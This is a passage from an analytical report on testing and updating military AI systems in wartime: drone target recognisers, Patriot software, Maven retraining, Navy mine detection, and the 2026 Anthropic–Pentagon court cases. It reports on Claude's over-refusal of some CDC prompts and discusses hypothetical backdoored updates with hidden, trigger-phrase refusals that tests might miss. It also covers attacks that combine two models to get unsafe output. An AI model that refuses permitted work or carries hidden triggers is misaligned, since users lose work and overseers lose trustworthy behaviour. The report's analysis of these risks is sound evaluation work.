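| Does the compressed version give the same labels, fast enough, on the drone's chip? | On a spare drone connected to the laptop |
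| Does it work from 300 metres up, in rain, with a vibrating camera? | In flights over a range |
| What does the autopilot do if the label flickers between "tractor" and "armoured vehicle"? | In a simulator, then over a range |
| Do operators notice its new mistakes? | In trials with crews |
| Will it cope with next week's camouflage? | Nowhere in advance |

A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose engineers try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing the 299-picture test by luck. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers would issue that version. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes civilian software that warns users when they have reused a test set too often. The paper describes 30,000 to 60,000 new labels for every 32 evaluations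 as reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds each. At the 30 seconds per label assumed for the drone's pictures, 30,000 labels would take 250 hours.

Tests with people cannot reach such numbers. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session led by military test specialists, estimates that most systems would get tens of participants at best. Thirty trials without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Yet testing with people matters because, as Helmer and colleagues point out, an algorithm with 95% reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90% if its users struggle to correct its mistakes. Boardman, of Britain's defence laboratory, told the session that testing must be repeated when the context or environment changes, "potentially rapidly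 and in theatre".

Testers can do some of this work before a war. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) gives them a checklist that includes whether a system has a procedure for swapping its model. If it has none, testers should ask to see the model retrained and redeployed during the live test. A unit would have to trust this process later, and the demonstration shows whether it works, but it doesn't show that any particular new version is good.

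### Quicker methods

A unit that lacks time for a full test can still check whether the new version is worse than the old one in anticipated ways. The simplest way is to keep a fixed set of old cases, including every one the system got wrong, and run each new version on them. This catches old errors that come back, but not errors on vehicles missing from the set, and the test becomes less reliable as the set is reused.

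Running both versions on the same new frames, as the crew might do with a stored model, reduces the labelling needed to compare them. If the versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 frames, the crew can examine those in 75 minutes, while labelling all 10,000 would take 83 hours. Suppose the new version is right in 120 of the 150 cases and the old one in 30. The new version is clearly better on these frames, and the crew have 30 new errors to study. But they still don't know the new version's error rate, since they haven't checked the other 9,850 frames.

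Another method doesn't require people to label the pictures. Testers change a picture in a way that shouldn't matter, for example by mirroring it or darkening it slightly, and check whether the recogniser's answer changes. A recogniser that consistently mistakes tractors for tanks would still pass, because its answer wouldn't change.

Simulation can cover scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense says that testing anything other than the actual software, on its intended operating system and processors, risks missing important failures. A unit could meet part of that condition by feeding simulated pictures into a spare drone. The larger problem is that a model may rely on details that people would not think to include in the pictures. If the recogniser has learned something from the texture of mud, and the simulator paints all mud the same brown, the test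 could make the recogniser look better or worse than it is. Helmer and colleagues say that nobody can yet simulate teams of people and machines effectively in a validated way.

Finally, the unit can release the new version to a few drones first. It could also keep the old version in control of the drone while the new one runs alongside and only records its labels, if the computer can run both. Limited release reduces the harm from a bad version, but it finds only common faults quickly. If two drones see a total of 30 tractors in a day, they have a 79% chance of exposing an error that affects one tractor in twenty, but only a 26% chance of exposing one that affects one in a hundred.

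### Systems that change without an update

Some decision-support systems can begin to perform differently than they did in testing, even if nobody has changed the model. This can happen with agentic systems, in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and often keeps a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced an agentic system called Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

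In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine how much confidence current tests can justify in such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them.

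One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different plans. Small errors also add up. If each of 20 steps had a 99% chance of being right and the errors were unrelated, all 20 would be right only 82% of the time. Running each test scenario once would therefore reveal little.

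Another assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group and passes this picture from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own inferences, which the incoming officer can't distinguish from observations. This stored data now affects the system's behaviour, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

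Testers also can't assume that a system is safe because each of its parts was approved. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from two supposedly safe models less than 3% of the time when they attacked each alone, and 43% of the time when they combined them. The experiment was a deliberate attack on an artificial combination, so the 43% doesn't predict how a military system would behave. The result is still a good reason to retest a whole decision-support system after replacing one of its models.

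The paper concludes that the public record does not support broad claims about how these systems will behave. Narrower claims could be defensible if the methods mature, for example that a system is acceptable for one role in stated conditions, or that software checks its most consequential actions against fixed rules before they take effect. Where evidence can't be obtained, the paper recommends that approvals have an expiry condition and that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Jin and Kapusta (2025) also organise assurance around explicit claims, in a framework meant to let the American military field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

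Richard and colleagues rely on public documents and about a dozen interviews, and they did no field tests. Secret programmes may do better than the public record suggests. Their argument that test evidence can expire even when nobody updates the system is still convincing, because it follows from giving a system a memory. They exclude ordinary machine learning, so the argument doesn't apply to the drone. A recogniser with fixed weights gives practically the same scores whenever it gets the same picture, and its test record goes out of date mainly because the fields and the enemy change.

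### Monitoring after release

If tests before release can't show that a changed system is fit to use, some of the evidence has to come from using it. The Department of Defense recommends comparing recent inputs with the training and test data to detect when conditions have changed. For the drone, software could report that today's pictures are much darker than any in the test set. Nobody has to label the new pictures for this, but the comparison doesn't show whether the recogniser is making more mistakes. The drone may also have to record data that it doesn't need for any single mission.

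To measure errors, somebody has to establish what the objects really were. A unit that can verify ten tractors a day would need a month to reach 299, and by then the season may have changed. A monitor that compares each week's false alarm rate only with the previous week's may never detect a gradual rise from 2% to 6% over several months. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline avoids this. For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and occasionally giving it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy and the system in use give different answers, staff know that the system has changed, but not which answer is better.

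Methods for monitoring AI after deployment are unsettled outside the armed forces too. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on how to do it. NIST, the American standards institute, published the report, which is based on three workshops and a literature review. Civilian practitioners usually have working networks and monitor systems that are not under fire, so a military unit facing jamming should expect to learn less about how its system is performing, and to learn it later.

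### Is a hasty repair safer than a known fault?

A commander could reply that all this sets the wrong standard. The old recogniser is known to mislabel 9% of tractors, so a repair that nobody has fully tested may still be the safer choice. This is sometimes right, and simple arithmetic shows when. Let $a$ be the expected number of false alarms a day with the old version, $b$ the number with a sound repair, and $d$ the additional number if the repair has broken something else. If the chance of such a breakage is $q$, the repair is better when

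$$b + q\,d < a \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{a-b}{d}$$

In an invented case, a drone sees 40 tractors and 100 other civilian vehicles a day. The old version flags 3.6 of the tractors. A sound repair would flag 0.4, but a bad one would also flag 10 of the other vehicles. If nobody reviews the flags, the repair is the better choice if the chance of a bad repair is below 32%.

The answer changes when a crew reviews the flags. Suppose the crew catches 15 of every 18 familiar errors but only 3 of every 8 unfamiliar ones, as in the earlier example.

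| False alarms a day | Nobody reviews the flags | A crew reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Sound repair | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Added by a bad repair | 10 | 6.25 |
| Repair is better if the chance of breakage is below | 32% | 6% |

Knowing about a fault therefore removes much of the reason to rush. A small test can also support this choice, even when it could never certify the system. A repair that mislabels 10% of other vehicles has only a 4.7% chance of labeling 29 pictures of them without a mistake. If the crew gave the repair a 50% chance of being bad before the test, a perfect score would lower that to about 4.5%, which is below both limits in the table, though only just below the second. The test would have to include the types of vehicle that the repair might have made the system worse at recognizing, and the crew would have to guess which those are.

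Counting false alarms also treats all errors as equal. A commander might accept several more tractors wrongly flagged as targets to avoid one wrongly flagged ambulance, or might care most about tanks that the new version no longer finds.

The commander's reply also leaves out other options. The crew could ground the drone, keep it away from farmland or require a person to confirm every target. Each of these would prevent most or all of the false alarms without changing the model's weights, though it would make the drone less useful militarily. A hasty repair is justified only if it is better than the best of these options, which it often won't be for a drone that hunts vehicles.

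A rushed repair is much easier to justify when the system protects people from attack. If a recogniser that guides interceptors fails to detect a new type of attack drone, switching it off leaves the troops with even less protection. A rushed repair that sometimes mistakes birds for drones may waste interceptors, but it could save lives the same night, provided that no friendly aircraft are in range. The case is stronger still if the unit keeps the old version loaded, so that it can undo the change, and somebody watches for signs that the new version is worse. The Patriot standby order of 2003 was also easy to reverse, but its danger became clear only when a launcher fired.

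## Who would have to be there, and what access would they need?

A crew that decides a hasty repair is worth the risk still needs people who can do it. Work on the tractor fault requires knowledge of machine learning, labelling, the drone, testing and law. The crew already know the drone and what is in the fields, so they can do some of the tasks themselves.

| Task | Knowledge it takes | Could the drone's crew do it? |
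|---|---|---|
| Read the log and check the threshold | The drone and its menus | Yes |
| Photograph a borrowed tractor in several settings | The drone, and what to vary | Yes, with a checklist |
| Label the pictures | Telling a tractor from a tank | Yes, but a new enemy vehicle may need an intelligence analyst |
| Draw a heatmap | Machine learning | Yes, with a ready-made tool, but they may misread it |
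| Retrain the model | Machine learning | Yes, with a ready-made tool, as long as nothing goes wrong |
| Decide what to test and whether the new version passed | Testing and statistics | No, though they could run a test that someone else designed |
| Check how the autopilot handles the new version's labels | The drone's engineering | No |
| Judge whether the change needs a new legal review | The law of armed conflict | No |

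Starting the training program is easy, but recognising a bad result is harder. For example, if the laptop resizes pictures slightly differently from the drone, the new version scores well on the laptop and badly in the air. A crew could spend a night collecting more tractor pictures without thinking to compare how the two devices resize them, which a specialist would probably check early.

Wood points out that soldiers can learn when simpler autonomous weapons will and won't work without also being the people who repair and design them. That is a good reason not to teach machine learning to every drone pilot, but someone else then has to do the repairs.

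### Specialists in uniform

The US Army created 49B, a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that serving officers could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026 and those selected would move into the field by 1 October. *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*, from the Association of the United States Army, adds that selected officers will receive graduate-level training and that applicants with technical backgrounds are the most competitive.

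DefenseScoop reported that it is unclear how many officers the Army wants in the career field, so outsiders can't tell whether any will be available to a unit near the front. The Army was also considering adding warrant officers. They may be better candidates for work near the front than officers with graduate degrees, whom headquarters will want, because warrant officers are the Army's technical experts and often spend a career on one kind of equipment.

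A second group of specialists would know the drone better than the model. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics, according to the National Law Review. The same article describes a Senate proposal to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests. The proposal could put operators and testers under one commander, but the House had not adopted it.

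The number of specialists needed depends heavily on how they are organised, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a brigade has 50 drone crews, each crew has one fault a month that needs a specialist, and each fault takes two days to fix. The brigade then needs 100 specialist days a month, or four people working 25 days each, and 30 such brigades need 120 people. But many crews fly the same model and will report the same fault. If ten crews share each fault and a specialist fixes it once for all of them, 12 specialists could cover all 30 brigades, though most crews would never meet a specialist.

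### Contractors near the front

The people who built a model usually know it best, and most of them work for companies. Company staff helped American soldiers retrain models on a firing range in 2025, and engineers have worked with units during wars through Project Maven and in Ukraine. A commander can order soldiers to stay under shelling, but contractors can resign or be brought home by their companies. If one of the few people who understand the training program is killed, finding a replacement may take months.

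Civilians also risk losing their legal protection from attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects them unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, designing and producing weapons in general is too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation, but helping troops carry out a specific operation can count. The guidance is not binding, and some states dispute parts of it.

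An engineer who improves the recogniser for the whole fleet from a distant city would therefore probably keep this protection, but one who adjusts it for an attack a few hours later might lose it. Most field repairs would fall between these cases, and the engineer may not know how the unit plans to use the drone. Legal protection also does little for an engineer in a workshop full of attack drones, because the enemy may lawfully attack the workshop.

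In a war between states, contractors whom the armed forces have authorised to accompany them are entitled to be prisoners of war if captured. But as civilians, they do not have a soldier's immunity from prosecution for taking part in the fighting, so the enemy could put the engineer on trial for the dawn attack.

### Remote help and simpler tools

A specialist working from a safe city can help many crews and avoids most of these dangers. Sending 400 pictures over the weak link in the earlier example took nearly two hours, but compressed speech needs less than 20 kilobits a second, a fifth of that link's capacity. The specialist could talk the crew through the tractor test and ask them to read out the scores. After hearing from many crews, the specialist may also notice that the false labels all began with the same software release, which one crew could not discover alone. But radio transmissions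 can reveal a crew's position, and jamming may cut the call halfway through a repair.

Software can do some of the specialist's work. The crew could sort pictures into folders, and a program could then mix in stored pictures of tanks and trucks, train the model, run a fixed test and block installation of any version that misses more tanks than the old one. The crew would not need to understand catastrophic forgetting, because the program's designers would already have allowed for it.

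Such a tool can handle only problems its designers foresaw. If a tired operator puts 40 tanks in the tractor folder, the tool may train on them without showing a warning. A better tool would show the operator every picture that the old model had confidently classified differently, but many of these would be the tractors whose classification the crew wanted to correct. An AI coding agent, like the one in Islam's experiment, could deal with less predictable faults. But the strongest agents run in data centres, so the crew would need a link to one, and they could not easily check the agent's work.

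For the tractor, a prepared tool and a specialist on the radio would probably be enough. A specialist has to travel when the fault involves the drone's hardware, secrecy rules forbid sending the data, or there is no link.

### What could stop an expert on site?

Even if a machine learning engineer reaches the barn, the drone's maker may have encrypted the model's weights. The memory card would then hold scrambled numbers, and only a protected part of the chip would hold the key. The engineer couldn't copy the model to a laptop, draw a gradient heatmap or train the model further.

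Encryption prevents people from reading a model, and the signature check prevents them from replacing it. The engineer can still test the model by pointing the camera at a tractor and seeing what label comes out.

Makers add these protections because drones crash in enemy territory. They may also disable the connectors that factory engineers use to find faults, or fit sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens the case. A friendly engineer who opens the case would also trigger the sensors, and could end up with a drone that no longer starts.

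An army could give the unit its own signing key so that the unit wouldn't have to wait for approval from the rear. But an enemy who captured the key could sign a false model. To limit the damage, the maker could issue keys that work only on one unit's drones and expire after a week. An expiry date is safer than a message cancelling the key, because a jammed drone might never receive the message.

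Even with the drone and every key, an engineer cannot make a good repair without several things that the drone does not carry.

| What the engineer needs | Why the drone is not enough | Why the owner might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The uncompressed weights | The drone holds only the rounded version | A competitor could copy the supplier's main product |
| A sample of the original training pictures | Training on tractors alone could make the model forget tanks | The pictures may come from secret sensors |
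| Labelled test pictures of every class | The drone stores what it saw, without correct labels | Anyone who has them can train a model to pass the test |
| The training and compression programs | The drone can only run the model | They may be trade secrets |

Secrecy rules can keep out even a trusted expert. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance. A company that starts the process when a war begins might not be cleared until most of the war is over. In a coalition, an ally may fly the same drone but not be allowed to see the images used to train it.

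The contract may also forbid the repair. In American defence contracts, the government's right to alter software depends largely on who paid to develop it, and commercial products usually come with the supplier's ordinary licence. An army can therefore own 50 drones without having the right to change their recogniser. It could buy that right, or pay the supplier to deposit the weights and pictures with a third party for use in an emergency. Both are likely to cost less while suppliers are still competing for the order.

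### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two court cases in 2026 concerned Anthropic's control over its model Claude, which Maven reportedly used to rank targets. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The California court describes these limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

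In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept, and it refused a day early. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

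The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which made him worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the executive's question with press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

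In a later statement, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, the worry was reasonable regardless of the company's technical abilities, because a commander might have to wait for a phone call or break a contract. Anthropic denied seeking any role in operational decisions. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use the other Anthropic executive had asked about.

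In Anthropic's main answer, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, stated that a deployed copy of Claude does not change by itself, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The government version contains a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. To change Claude, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that model before approving it. Ramasamy works for one side in the dispute, but the government offered no evidence against his account.

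The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They were concerned instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic described the remaining fear as hidden limits that the Pentagon's tests might not catch.

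Tests could miss such limits. If a new version wrongly refused one prompt in 10,000, a test of 299 typical prompts would have only a 3% chance of including a refusal, and testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. A saboteur could also make the fault appear only in response to a phrase that testers would never think to type. Restrictions can cause problems without sabotage, too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this argument also applies to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

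### How the courts ruled

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. It also held that the first of the two laws, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic. The court saw no reason to suspect sabotage by a company that had stated its restrictions openly. It set the designation aside, and according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court's injunction is permanent.

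On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. That law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. The company had said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes the behaviour of each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

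Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate", which the law lists alongside words such as "sabotage", should cover only deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that Anthropic's successor would otherwise have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The Washington case has not ended. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until a court or the Pentagon decides otherwise, the second designation keeps Claude out of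 Pentagon work.

### Who can change a deployed model?

Under the arrangement the California court described, no single party could repair Claude during an operation. Anthropic could train a new version but could not reach the copy in use. The Pentagon could test a version, reject it or stop using it, but depended on Anthropic for a better one. Changing supplier was also slow. Even after Hegseth declared an urgent risk to national security, the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove the model.

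The answer would be different for a model that runs on the supplier's computers and reaches users over a network. The supplier could change or withdraw it at any moment, but could also correct a fault within hours. A staff that relies on such a model needs to know where it runs, who can replace it, and what the contract permits.

Training a general-purpose language model like Claude takes a data centre. The drone's recogniser fits in a few megabytes, so a unit with the right files and keys could retrain it on a computer in a truck. The recogniser's supplier has no usage policy to train into it, but could still limit what the unit does by leaving a class of vehicle out of the recogniser or keeping the only signing key.

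The appeals court's reasoning might apply to that supplier too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that any developer who can push software updates could now count as a supply chain risk. Yet a unit that cannot retrain its own recogniser needs a supplier who can send updates quickly. A drone could require both the supplier and the army to sign every new model. Neither could then change the recogniser alone, but the crew in the barn would have to wait for both signatures.

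## What do wars show about changing weapon software during a campaign?

Keys, contracts and secrecy rules can delay a change to a weapon's software, but armed forces were making such changes during wars long before weapons used learned models. In the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers modified the Patriot air defence system's software six times. One version corrected a fault that had contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers, but it reached their base the day after they died.

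### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery that protected the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 of them. It therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so after $T$ hours the error was

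$$9.5 \times 10^{-8} \times 36{,}000 \times T \approx 0.0034\,T \text{ seconds}$$

The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, which gives a timing error of about a third of a second. GAO calculates that this shifted the range gate, the region where the radar looked for the missile next, by 687 metres, so the Scud was outside it.

The Army already knew about the fault. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli recordings that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours. Engineers corrected the code and released the new version on 16 February, but it took another ten days to reach Dhahran because staff had to arrange flights and road transport during the war.

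The crew could have removed the error without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The system would lose a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. The shift grew steadily, so the Israeli figure of 20% after eight hours implied a limit of 20 hours. The officials did not calculate this limit from the data. They assumed that no crew would run a battery for so long, and their message to users on 21 February warned of "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting every eight hours would have put the Dhahran battery out of action for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours, compared with at least one to two hours for installing each new software version.

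Diagnosing the fault required recordings of the Patriot in operation, but the system had no built-in recorder. American commanders chose not to connect their portable recorders because they believed one might cause the system to shut down unexpectedly. Their worry was reasonable, since connecting extra equipment to a weapon is also a field modification. Israeli commanders took the risk, and the Americans learned of the fault from the Israeli data.

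GAO does not describe how the Project Office tested the correction before releasing it. Only among the steps taken by the following September does it mention an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems. The auditors checked the correction themselves by redoing the key calculations, which was possible because engineers had written the faulty arithmetic by hand. Redoing calculations would not show whether a retrained recogniser works, because it can do every multiplication correctly and still give the wrong label.

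Dhahran is therefore good evidence that engineers can diagnose and correct weapon software during a campaign. It is weaker evidence that they can do so in the field, because the engineers were in Alabama. The crew most needed an instruction to restart the computer well before 20 hours had passed, which could have been sent in a short radio message.

### Libraries of enemy radars

Electronic-warfare systems on aircraft detect enemy radars and help counter them. To recognise a radar, the system compares its signal with a mission data file, a library of known threats and countermeasures. A hypothetical entry might identify a signal between 9.1 and 9.3 gigahertz that pulses 1,000 times a second as coming from a certain missile battery, and specify how to jam it. If the enemy changes the radar's frequency to 9.5 gigahertz, the signal no longer matches the entry.

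An engineer can read that entry and widen its range to 9.6 gigahertz without altering any other entry, whereas retraining a recogniser changes weights it uses for every class. But if a friendly ship has a radar at 9.4 gigahertz with the same pulse rate, the aircraft will now treat the ship as a missile battery. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also too broad in 2003.

For the US Air Force, specialists in the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida do much of this work. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a front-line unit sends the wing the data it has collected, and people and AI programs analyse the data to work out how to retune existing systems against the new threat. The wing then produces new mission data files, in different formats for different systems. It used to update F-15 and B-52 aircraft every three months, and its commander, Colonel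 Joshua Koslov, set a goal of three hours.

In June 2024 Koslov told C4ISRNET that more than half of the 70 systems his wing handled were at or below three hours. He was assessing his own wing and had reason to want the number to look good. But he has also acknowledged the difficulty, and after a wartime reprogramming exercise called Rapid Raven, Air Combat Command quoted him as saying that three hours is "an easy thing to say but a harder thing to do".

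The wing takes longer with a system it does not know. In August 2024, one of its squadrons announced that it had worked with European colleagues on the F-16s that Denmark and the Netherlands were giving to Ukraine. The aircraft carried an electronic-warfare system unfamiliar to the Americans, and Kyiv Post reports that producing a mission data file for it took two weeks. That is still fast for a campaign, but more than a hundred times as long as the three-hour goal.

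American F-35s on patrol in Europe in 2022 gave a better example of how a fault is discovered. The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine’s F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* quotes a wing commander whose jet did not identify a Russian SA-20 air defence system, although intelligence staff had said it was there. The radar may have been operating in a mode that Russia had kept in reserve for war. The jet flagged the object, and troops updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system, according to an account on the website of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35. The pilot knew the label was missing because he had intelligence reports to compare it with, but a drone crew looking at an unfamiliar vehicle often won't have a second source.

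Delivery no longer has to take ten days. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a test in which an E-3G radar aircraft received new electronic-warfare data in flight. The same method might one day deliver a new recogniser to a drone in the air, if the drone had a link and someone had already trained and approved the model. It would not shorten the analysis on the ground.

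The Air Force tests these mission data files. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force's EMSO wing* (2026) describes a general watching staff validate and verify them at Eglin in March 2026. Air Combat Command also describes a faster wartime process that uses a risk matrix for mission data, presumably so that commanders can accept a file with known gaps when they need it quickly. An enemy would learn from the files' test results which radars an aircraft fails to recognise, so the Air Force has good reason to keep those results secret.

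### Project Maven's first updates

Project Maven is the clearest public example of engineers retraining an image-recognition model during a war, and it grew into today's Maven Smart System. In 2017 its model identified people, vehicles and buildings in video from small ScanEagle drones, to help intelligence analysts in the campaign against Islamic State. Gregory Allen (2017) says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team had to build its own computing clusters because the Pentagon had none suited to training.

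Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that a Pentagon model identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into its trial. The model had learned from archived video of the Middle East, but its team deployed it in a place with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The team refined it six times in about eight days, and its accuracy rose to around 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the first five days in a new place were the time to refine the model.

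In May 2018 another Maven officer, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, explained how the updates worked. If the model labelled a palm tree as a person, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the frames just before and after the mistake. The team took those frames out of the theatre, and people relabelled them, including some airmen waiting for security clearances. The developer then retrained the model and sent it back. C4ISRNET quotes Floyd as saying the process took "a day or so or even less".

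Floyd said the team retrained the model six times in five days in Africa Command, while Shanahan described six refinements in eight days in the Middle East. They may have been describing different deployments, or one of them may have misremembered. Either way, each version took about a day, which is close to the 13 hours estimated earlier for the tractor repair.

Maven's analysts could also use a slider to change, on the spot, how confident the model had to be before it flagged something. Floyd said that some might want it at 80%, while others might lower it to 20% to catch things that people would normally miss, and that the model had found such things a couple of times during deployments. This was a true field modification, and it was fairly safe because an analyst looked at every result.

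The rise from 60% to 80% is impressive, but neither officer said how many objects the team had checked, and without that number chance can't be ruled out. If the team checked 20 objects each time, the model got 12 right at first and 16 at the end. Even if the updates had changed nothing and the model was right 70% of the time throughout, a rise at least that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in nine. With 200 objects each time, it would almost never occur by chance. The later video may also have been easier, and a single percentage does not show whether the remaining errors were missed people or trees labelled as people.

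Maven's errors can have worse consequences now than in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says that the Pentagon reportedly used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, and names Maven as one of the systems involved. A mistaken label that would have wasted an analyst's time in 2017 could now put a building on a list of targets. The 2017 updates show that daily retraining is feasible, but they don't show that it would be safe when Maven is used to help select targets.

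### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The US Navy's work on underwater drones comes closer to a weapon's target-recognition software, since crews use the results to decide where it is safe to sail and what to destroy. The project, called AMMO, began in autumn 2022 with five companies, which ExecutiveBiz lists as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. They built tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying the models that detect underwater threats.

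Everyone involved agrees that updates became much faster, but they disagree on how much. The Defense Innovation Unit says the time fell from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims that retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and installation on the drones from six months to six days. Latent AI claims an 18-fold reduction, which would cut six months to about ten days. The companies, which were all selling the technology, may have timed different parts of the process.

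Military officials have given some confirmation of the Navy's updates to its mine-recognition models. Verdict quotes a Navy commander, Eli Ford, saying that the new models were trained against "an expanded threat environment". Latent AI quotes Commodore Shaun Lieb saying that the Navy had updated its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance". Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg, in a report carried by gCaptain, that the effort had helped to halve the time needed to search the sea floor for mines. That result is useful in practice, but it measures the benefit of having a recogniser at all and does not compare the versions before and after an update.

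In April 2026, during an uneasy ceasefire with Iran, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand this work. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones trained to find Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year if the Navy had to move them to the Strait of Hormuz. His example was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment.

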